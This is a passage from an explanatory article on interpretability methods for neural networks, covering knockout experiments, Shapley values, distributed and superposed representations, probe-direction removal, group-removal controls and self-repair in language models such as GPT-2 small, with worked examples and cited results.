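The sum runs over every set that lacks $i$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those modules join before $i$. In the example, A adds 0.8 if it joins before B and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.4. B's value is also 0.4, and C's is 0.2.

If three voters all favour the right answer and two votes are enough to give it, removing any one voter leaves the answer unchanged. Each knockout therefore scores zero, as it would for a module with no role. Shapley values distinguish the two cases. When the voters join one at a time, the second to join changes the result from failure to success. Each voter is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, while a module with no role has a value of zero.

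But three modules in a chain also get 1/3 each, because the task succeeds only when the last one joins, and each is last in two of the six orders. With three backups, the first to join is enough for success, and each is first in two of the six orders. Shapley values always add up to the total gain from all the modules, and modules with interchangeable roles get equal shares, so any mechanism with three interchangeable modules gives them 1/3 each.

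| Modules present | Vote, two needed | Chain | Backups | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from one knockout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value divides credit among the modules but does not identify the mechanism. The four mechanisms differ in their scores for one and two modules, and averaging discards those separate scores. A researcher who has run the knockouts needed to calculate Shapley values should therefore report these scores along with the Shapley values.

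In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network* (2022), Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and combined knockouts on a small network that played an arcade game. They knew all of its wiring and could disable every node and connection, alone and in combination. Single knockouts gave a biased picture of the elements' contributions and missed important details that combined knockouts captured.

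Shapley values are harder to compute for larger networks. Exact values for the 20 first-layer neurons of the digit classifier would require testing about a million subnetworks. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require far too many to test, so researchers have to estimate the average from a sample of orders. The average also gives equal weight to every stage, from an almost empty network to an almost complete one, so much of a module's value comes from networks that lack many of their parts. Such networks can be nearly useless, as in ResNet-18, and a module's effect on them may reveal little about its role in the intact network.

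## What goes wrong when a function is spread over many units?

Knockout damage and Shapley values rank units as if each made its own contribution. But a network can also hold information in a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons, none of which is dedicated to that information. Removing neurons from such a representation can produce the same damage curve as a vote, even when the network computed only a single quantity.

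### One signal copied to a hundred neurons

Suppose a network computes one signal, +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and copies it to 100 neurons. Each copy picks up its own random noise with a standard deviation of 5, so a neuron that receives +1 might easily output −3 or 7. The network averages the neurons and answers according to the sign. With $k$ neurons left, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{k}$, so the network is right with probability

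$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table compares this with two variations. In one, the network counts the neurons' signs and takes the majority. In the other, the noise enters once, before the copying, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Neurons left | Separate noise, average | Separate noise, majority of signs | One noise source before copying |
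|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 86.9% | 97.7% |
| 25 | 84.1% | 79.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 97.7% |

When neurons have separate noise, removing them lowers accuracy as smoothly under averaging as under vote counting. Each neuron predicts the answer better than chance, the contributions add up without interaction, and no neuron is indispensable. When the noise enters before the signal is copied to the neurons, removing 99 of them doesn't lower accuracy. The network computes one signal in both cases, so the shape of the accuracy curve depends on where the noise enters, not on how many judgements the network made.

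Trained networks usually run without random noise, but a neuron's response to parts of the input unrelated to the signal can have the same effect, raising its output on some inputs and lowering it on others.

A vote in the stricter sense needs evidence that the members computed separately. Suppose the signal is right on only 90% of inputs. The 100 neurons give the right answer 88.2% of the time, and adding more neurons can never raise this above 90%, because the neurons also copy the signal's errors. Independent voters have no such limit. If eleven of them are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92.2% of the time. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by testing upstream units. If one knockout earlier in the network removes the signal from all 100 neurons, they were carrying copies.

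Averaging noisy copies can reasonably be called a useful kind of vote, since the neurons' noise is independent and averaging raises accuracy from 57.9% to 97.7%. But it protects the answer against noise and damage in the neurons, not against a mistake in the original computation. People usually consult several judges to guard against that second kind of error.

### The number of voters depends on the axes

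The activity of 100 neurons is a point in a space with 100 axes, one for each neuron. A linear readout multiplies each activity $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the products:

$$y = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

Every linear readout is therefore a sum of contributions, but rotating the axes and the weights together changes the contributions without changing their total. In the example, the signal has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in every direction. If $m$ axes share the signal equally, each carries $10/\sqrt{m}$.

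| Axes that carry the signal | Accuracy from one of them alone | Accuracy after removing one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50% |

The same network thus has a hundred weak voters, four fairly good ones or a single dictator, depending on which axes we choose, so finding a hundred weak neurons doesn't prove that the network votes. Finding one decisive direction isn't evidence against voting either. If eleven modules score the input separately and the network adds their scores, the total still lies along one direction, and deleting that direction destroys the answer.

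Some axes have a better claim to be real units than others. An ordinary neuron applies its cut-off at zero to its own total, so a rotated set of neurons would compute something else. An attention head has its own attention pattern, and removing the whole head has the same effect however we draw the axes of the residual stream. The coordinates of the stream itself have a much weaker claim. If $h$ is the stream and $W$ the weights of a module that reads it, we can rotate the stream by a matrix $Q$ and undo the rotation in the weights:

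$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW.$$

According to *ARO* (2026), a transformer with a common type of normalization computes exactly the same function if all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream are rotated together. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirmed this identity numerically to within about $10^{-14}$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for an idealised class of networks, that two networks can be equivalent without sharing any residual stream coordinate.

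Training can still favour some axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) relays one possible reason, that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, does not treat all rotations alike. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how much the axes matter in 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated axis of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small drop that appeared in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they could find gave a higher correlation than the models' own axes. These tests compare what units respond to, not what happens when they are removed, but they suggest that knocking out one coordinate of the stream is only a little more meaningful than knocking out a random direction.

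Choosing the wrong axes can also spoil a knockout without any visible error. In GPT-2, the heads of a layer produce their outputs side by side, and a matrix mixes them before the result enters the stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes existing code that was meant to zero one head but zeroed a slice of the mixed output, where every head contributes to every number. Huang compared this with the correct knockout for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. The effects of the two knockouts had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

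### Units that serve several functions

Many neurons are what interpretability researchers call polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. As de Varda and colleagues note, neuroscientists have found similar neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving those features overlapping directions.

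For example, two neurons can represent three features as long as only one occurs at a time. Feature A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87), and C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). To score a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's current activity by that feature's value for the neuron and adds the products. The feature that is present scores 1 and the other two score −0.5.

When neuron 1 is set to zero, the network can't detect A but still recognises B and C. When neuron 2 is set to zero, it still recognises A but can't tell B from C. Neuron 1 also supplies a quarter of the scores for B and C, and only neuron 2 separates the two. A researcher who tested only A would miss this and conclude that neuron 1 is the neuron for A and that neuron 2 does nothing.

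Kadem and Zheng argue that if removing a head lowers performance, the head must have been contributing causally, though they list polysemanticity among the complications. Even when this inference is right, the head may not be specialized for the tested task. For example, Huang selected the five heads that mattered most for copying, then removed them one at a time on new examples. On average, the log-probability of the right word fell by 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads. This result alone doesn't justify calling the five "copying heads", because removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to simple additions by about 0.27. The difference between the copying and addition effects was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger repetition (p = 0.274).

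As with dissociations, the remedy is to test other functions too. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this within a single Sudoku board. It used 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Replacing the output of the neurons tied to one cell with its average lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and raised the other cell's by 0.66. Since both measurements come from the same run, general damage to the network cannot explain the difference.

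*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between classes in the image classifier ResNet-50. The researchers removed channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in an image. Removing the 2% of channels most relevant to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely intact.

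Their measurements also show how a knockout can miss a channel that has strong effects. In the early layers, channels that pushed strongly for an answer at some positions in the image also tended to push strongly against it at others. A knockout removes both effects at once, so it measures only their net effect, which may be close to zero.

### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

If the information lies along a direction, a researcher can remove the direction and leave the neurons in place. The usual way to find one is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. If the probe's direction is $w$, with length 1, the knockout replaces the activity $h$ with

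$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

In the example with 100 neurons, removing the signal's direction can delete the whole signal while leaving the other 99 directions untouched. Removing neurons could not do that, because every neuron carries some of the signal along with other information.

However, the information can survive along other directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained several kinds of small network on tasks such as parity, which asks whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. Jiang then removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the altered activity. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked, for instance 98.8% against 98.7% in a Mamba network.

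Jiang explains this with two neurons that both carry the answer $y$, so $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first neuron, the knockout leaves $(0, y)$. The network then fails if it uses the first neuron, although the second still carries $y$, and succeeds if it uses the second, although it may depend on $y$ completely. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$. Deleting the diagonal direction would remove both copies, but a probe can be perfectly accurate without finding that direction.

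Jiang therefore kept training new probes and removing their directions until no probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions. Both tests used parity and a task that requires tracking the order of three objects. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the information seem unnecessary. But removing the full set destroyed 78% to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions destroyed at most 3.9%.

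The improved method also has limits. It usually had to remove more than half of the directions in a layer, which is not a precise cut. On a third task, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, removing 100 random directions destroyed 31% to 64% of above-chance accuracy, so Jiang had to compare smaller cuts. Removing 32 directions chosen by the method destroyed 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random ones destroyed 4%. One Mamba network still solved the parity task after probes could no longer read the answer. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, which linear probes cannot detect.

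Overlapping features cause a further problem, because deleting one feature's direction removes part of the others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identified two directions in the residual stream whose deletion destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to copy repeated sequences in six language models. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But deleting the two identified directions also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. In Pythia-6.9B, the average log-probability of the next word fell by 8.6, so the model typically gave the right word about 1/5,000 of its previous probability. A model this badly damaged would fail at almost anything, so its failure to copy is weak evidence of what the two directions are for. The evidence from GPT-2 small is better, since the fall there was only 1.6.

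Removing random directions is a weak control if the chosen directions carry much more of the network's activity. As a stricter control, Jiang also removed random directions along which the activity varied about as much as it did along the probe's direction. This did almost no harm, so the amount of activity removed does not explain the damage from removing the probe's direction.

### When a knockout does nothing

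A knockout with no measurable effect may mean that the module has no role, or that a hidden backup took over. The effect may also be too small to detect. Removing 5 of the 100 noisy neurons lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, which a test on a few hundred inputs would probably miss. Sometimes the score is already as low as it can go. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered none of the 200 additions correctly, so no knockout could have lowered its accuracy.

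A study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, shows how hard a null result can be to interpret. Other researchers have used the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether attention predicts which genes change when experimenters silence a given gene. The score is the probability that an affected gene receives more attention than an unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The intact model scored 0.704 over 280 silenced genes.

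Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory relationships, then set the best ones to zero.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the losses from removing top-ranked heads was statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads caused a significant loss, but removing 50 had no significant effect, so the result for 20 is hard to interpret.

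Kendiukhov describes the finding as "distributed redundancy" but also concludes that the heads make no causal contribution to the predictions. These are different claims, because if the heads were redundant, removing enough of them together should eventually do serious harm. No removal lowered the score below 0.697, so Kendiukhov never found the point at which the supposed redundancy runs out.

The knockout results support the claim that the heads have no role only if the test could have detected one. The intact score of 0.704 matches the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the knockout scores were also measured there, changes later in the model could not have affected them. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 had exactly zero effect, as did removing the neuron blocks of layers 13 to 15, since all of these act after layer 13's attention. Removing the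 neuron block of layer 8, which comes earlier, did change the score. The exact zeros may therefore result from the design of the test, in which case they are not evidence about the model.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions affected the model. Disturbing the top-ranked heads changed its logits 23 times as much as disturbing the same number of random heads. This rules out the possibility that the knockout failed, and it suggests that the heads have a role in the model's output that the attention score does not measure.

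The attention patterns may also have contained little information about gene regulation. A gene's variance alone predicted the affected genes with a score of 0.881, and adding attention to such simple measures did not improve the predictions. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a known regulatory mechanism that the test correctly detects. The results therefore do not establish redundancy or the absence of a role.

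Heads may also be the wrong units to remove. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that Geneformer stores its features in heavy superposition. A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), removes features instead of heads, in combinations of up to three. This tests redundancy more directly, because it can show whether features that seem dispensable when removed individually matter when removed together.

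### Controls for removing a group

Removing many modules at once avoids some false null results, but it may hurt the network's performance no matter which modules are removed. Researchers therefore compare the effect of removing the chosen group with that of removing random groups, as Filan and colleagues did with clusters of neurons. A size-matched control removes the same number of modules. A layer-matched control also removes the same number from each layer, since a module's importance often depends on its depth.

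*The Communication Map* used both. In six models, it grouped heads by the connections between their weights and removed the group that held most of the heads known to copy repeated sequences. The table gives the percentage of copying ability that each removal destroyed. A figure above 100 means the model predicted a sequence worse the second time than the first.

| Model | Heads in the group | Group removed | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
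|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The two smaller GPT-2 models give the clearest results, because both controls did almost no harm. In GPT-Neo, removing the group destroyed 101.3%, but removing 32 random heads from outside the group destroyed 63.5%. The model is so fragile that its result is not evidence for the group, and *The Communication Map* treats it as a caveat. In Pythia-160M, the layer-matched control did about four times as much damage as the size-matched one, so part of the group's effect comes from which layers its heads are in.

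Pythia-2.8B is harder to interpret because its two controls disagree. The group holds 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers have too few other heads for a separate layer-matched control, so the control had to include 222 heads from the group. Its 90.5% is therefore closer to the result of removing half of the group than to a control result. This figure also limits how redundant the group can be, since the 221 members left in place preserved little of the copying ability.

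The size-matched control removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the group, and the model lost only 2.9% of its copying ability. This is strong evidence that most heads outside the group are unnecessary for copying, even when removed together. But it does not test the effect of removing as many heads from each layer as the group's removal did. A better test would remove a smaller part of the group, so that each layer has enough outside heads for a matching control.

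The number of random groups also matters, and each control in the table is the median of only five. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, it would still do more damage than all five about one time in six. Huang used 1,000 random sets of five heads and calculated each set's effect by averaging the damage from single-head knockouts. This takes little compute even for many controls, but it doesn't measure the damage from removing five random heads together.

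## Why does a network partly recover from a knockout?

Even a well-controlled knockout can understate a module's contribution, because later modules may change their outputs and partly compensate for the missing module. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run of the network, with no change to the weights, because the later modules receive a different input.

### Completing a name in GPT-2 small

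The standard example is how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the main alternative is "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in 2022. Early heads pass on information about the repeated name. Three later heads, the name movers, then attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and write that name into the residual stream. Two negative name movers write in the opposite direction, lowering the score for "Mary". Eight backup name movers contribute little to the answer until the three name movers are knocked out.

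The intact model favours the right name by an average margin of 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the damage from removing these heads:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate damages | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name movers reduces the margin by only about a ninth, while removing all eleven heads reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone. Even then, about half of the margin remains, so other parts of the network also contribute to the answer.

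A second measurement, of each head's direct contribution, shows where the recovery comes from. A head's direct contribution is the amount its own output adds to the margin, excluding its effects on later modules.

| Source | Intact network | Without the 3 name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin, including parts other than heads | 2.57 | 2.29 |

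If nothing else had changed, removing the name movers would have lowered the logit difference by 2.52. The backups restored 1.11 of this, and the other 133 heads restored 1.16. These include the negative name movers, whose opposition weakens when the name movers are gone. So even in the best-known example of backup heads, the backups account for only about half of the recovery.

### Two ways for fixed weights to compensate

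Suppose module A adds its output, $a = 4$, to the margin, and a later module takes $a$ as input. Removing A sets $a$ to 0. In one network, the later module is a backup, B, which adds $2-a$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it adds nothing in the intact network and 2 once A is gone. In another network, the later module is a counterweight, C, which adds $-a/2$, so it subtracts 2 in the intact network and nothing once A is gone. In both networks, removing A lowers the margin by 2 instead of 4, although B and C compute the same functions as before.

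| Damage to the margin | Network with backup B | Network with counterweight C |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 2 | 2 |
| Remove only the later module | 0 | −2 |
| Remove both | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction | +2 | +2 |

The interaction, the joint damage minus the two separate damages, is the same in both networks, so a positive interaction doesn't prove there is a backup. The separate knockouts are more informative. Removing B has no effect while A is present but lowers the margin by 2 once A is gone. Removing C raises the margin while A is present and has no effect once A is gone.

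### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave it the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The second was the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

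"The Hydra Effect" compares a layer's direct contribution to the answer with the drop in the answer's score when that layer is removed. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It was expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the neuron blocks that had been pushing against the answer also pushed less. Both changes offset part of the loss from removing layer 18.

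McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Their model was trained without dropout or any other method that randomly leaves out parts of the network, so self-repair doesn't require training that prepares a network for missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual statements. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the output does not lose when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

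Averaged over a million words and word fragments, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly. For the same head, the recovery could be negligible on one word and exceed the original loss on another. Some of the recovery came from neurons in late layers that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. Only a few neurons did this on any given prompt, and they differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

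### Recovery from normalisation

Part of the recovery would occur even if no other head or neuron changed its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, because that output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. The network then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges everything left in the stream.

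Rushing and Nanda worked out the effect for a head in the last layer, where no later module can respond. If the head contributed $d$ to the right word's logit $\ell$, and its replacement contributes nothing, the new logit is

$$\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\ell - d).$$

Suppose the logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 11.5, and rescaling gives 1.02 × 11.5, or 11.73. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up nearly half of the loss.

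Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of words where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of those words when they replaced the head's output with its output on random text, for 99% when they used its average output, and for all of them when they used zero. Setting a helpful head's output to zero sometimes even raised the logit of the right word. Overall, they estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

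Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot change which answer ranks first. It also usually changes a margin by less than it changes a single logit. A 2% increase adds 0.24 to a logit of 12 but only about 0.05 to a margin of 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers from GPT-2 small while holding the normalisation scale at its value in the intact network. The backups kept about 81% of their increase in importance, so normalisation explains little of their response.

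### Searching for hidden backups

The proof in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup can look irrelevant uses a network with a main module, a backup and a third module that has no effect on the output. The network's logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a\,]\,w,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the main module is present and 0 if it is not, $a$ is the backup's activity, and $w$ is the change in the logits that produces the answer. Both the backup and the useless module have an activity of 1. While the main module is present, $a$ drops out of the formula. Removing either of the other two modules changes nothing, and neither do small changes in their activity. Any score based on a module's own activity, gradient and single knockout must therefore rate them equally. But once the main module is gone, the backup supplies all of $w$ and the useless module still supplies nothing.

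Conditional co-ablation therefore tests whether a candidate matters more once a chosen set of main modules is gone. If removing the candidate changes the logits by $c$ in the intact network and by $c'$ without the main modules, its score is

$$\mathcal E(c') - \mathcal E(c).$$

The function $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change. For each prompt, it takes the variance of the change across all possible next words, weighted by the probabilities the intact network gives them, and then averages over prompts. For small changes, $\mathcal E$ is about twice the KL divergence.

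The KL divergence can make contributions that add look as if they interact. This score avoids that problem because, if the contributions add, removing the candidate changes the logits by the same amount whether or not the main modules are present, and the score is exactly zero. A backup scores above zero because its effect grows when the main modules are removed. The pure counterweight C scores below zero because removing it has an effect only while A is present.

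The score also captures interactions among more than two modules. With two main modules $s$ and $t$, the effect of a candidate $u$ changes by

$$c' - c = I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust},$$

where $I_{us}$ and $I_{ut}$ are pairwise interactions and $I_{ust}$ exists only among all three. Larger sets add more terms in the same way. The last term is the one that reveals three perfect backups, which a pairwise test misses.

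On the name-completion task, the researchers removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by the probability that it placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score computed from the intact network. A version that added up only pairwise interactions scored 0.927, so interactions among more than two heads mattered little here.

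The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. To test whether the ranking had picked out heads that are sensitive to any damage, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average of only about 0.40.

In another test, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact network, so that they could not respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters. But this drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contributions had risen when they could respond. Other modules may have made up for some of the missing response.

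The high score of 0.941 needs some qualification because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the same name movers, which gives an advantage to any method that does the same. The researchers therefore chose a second reference set of five heads without using any knockouts. On this set, conditional co-ablation still scored 0.983, while the damage from single knockouts scored 0.444.

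But finding the backups may not require a knockout. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact network follows the name movers' activity gave 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of each module by itself. The backups in GPT-2 small are also not perfectly hidden, since they contribute 0.57 to the intact margin.

Other tasks have no documented backups to check the scores against, so the researchers compared the scores with how much damage resulted from preventing each head's response. The rankings agreed more than chance would predict in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123. The method also requires researchers to already know which main modules to remove.

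### Replacement values as doses

In a rival account, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later modules respond to the earlier module's signal all the time, and that a knockout only changes the strength of that signal rather than making them start to compensate.

To measure the strength, Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Suppose a neuron outputs $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing its output on the first prompt with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

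$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal output, −1 is its output on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, where the output favours neither answer.

For example, a neuron might output 5 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. On the true statement, replacing the output with 3 gives a dose of 0, and replacing it with 1 gives a dose of −1. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.5, which signals "false" more strongly than the neuron's normal output on the false statement. On the false statement, zero has a dose of +1.5 and strengthens the neuron's normal signal. Zero is therefore far from neutral for this neuron. Replacing the output with its average over equal numbers of true and false statements may be neutral overall but not for each pair. If the two outputs in a pair are nearly equal, the formula divides by a small number, so the dose can be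 large. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 for average values.

They tested four language models with seven to nine billion parameters on whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different doses. At each dose, they measured a later unit's contribution by replacing its output with its output on the partner prompt and recording how far the margin fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

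$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons favour neither answer, and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to them. A unit with a positive slope passes their signal on. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an "own" of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so it subtracts about 2.95 from the margin in the intact model and 1.79 when the core neurons are neutral. Making the core neurons neutral would therefore produce a recovery of 1.16 from this neuron, although it still opposes the right answer.

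Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. These proportions may not hold for the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The count of 68 is based only on the slopes. To test how straight the responses were, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range. A slightly curved line predicted these points better, so the responses were gradual but only roughly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

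Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because they deleted heads, which shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced a neuron's output with its value on another prompt, which doesn't necessarily shorten it.

They then applied the method to name completion in GPT-2 small, varying the dose of two name movers together. Ten of the heads that Wang and colleagues had described are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five heads that Ahmad and colleagues label as backups had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, which add up to −0.31, and the third name mover had a slope of −0.05. These effects may overlap, so their sum is only a rough guide, but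 it suggests that most of the recovery came from the negative name mover, which pushes against the right answer.

### A switch or a line?

The two accounts differ less than their terms suggest. Ahmad and colleagues call any unit with a negative slope a counterweight, even if it always adds to the right answer's margin. Suppose a head's "own" is 0.2 and its slope is −0.1. It adds 0.1 to the margin in the intact network and 0.2 when the name movers are neutral. This head never lowers the margin, and most people would call it a backup.

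The documented backups appear to be of this kind. Removing them one at a time from the intact network causes a total loss of 0.37, so as a group they already support the right name. The seven negative slopes therefore show that seven heads contribute more to the answer as the name movers contribute less, not that those heads work against it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a backup switches on when the main signal is lost or responds gradually all along. A full knockout cannot settle this, because it compares only two states and a line can pass through any two points. Weakening the main module by degrees can. In the earlier example, B switches on when A's output falls below 2, while C responds in proportion:

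| Output of A | Recovery from B | Recovery from C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 2 | 2 |

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much removing a backup lowered the margin at each step. Averaged over the eight backups, the fall was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090, and 0.104 with them gone. The effect grew almost linearly and started above zero, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better than the idea that dormant heads become active.

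The evidence is not conclusive, because the average could rise steadily even if each backup switched on abruptly, but at a different point or at different points on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each head separately, but averaged over 300 pairs of prompts. Curves for individual heads on individual prompts would be a better test. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some modules may be true switches that don't respond to the main signal until it disappears.

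The results for single heads are also less certain than the overall pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents head 6 in layer 10 as a typical hidden backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero. The difference may come from the interventions, since *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed three heads and Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two. It may also come from the measures, since only Ahmad and colleagues included effects that pass through later modules.

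Ahmad and colleagues' count of seven heads depends on details of the analysis. When they chose the replacement values another way, all ten heads passed. When they left the intact network out of the fit, two of the reachable heads failed, but one head that comes before the name movers passed. The name movers cannot affect that head, so its slope must be an error.

### The mix differs between models

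Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the recovery comes from each source. They also used name completion. In each model they removed retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its logit as the name movers do. They then split the loss of margin, $H$, as follows:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

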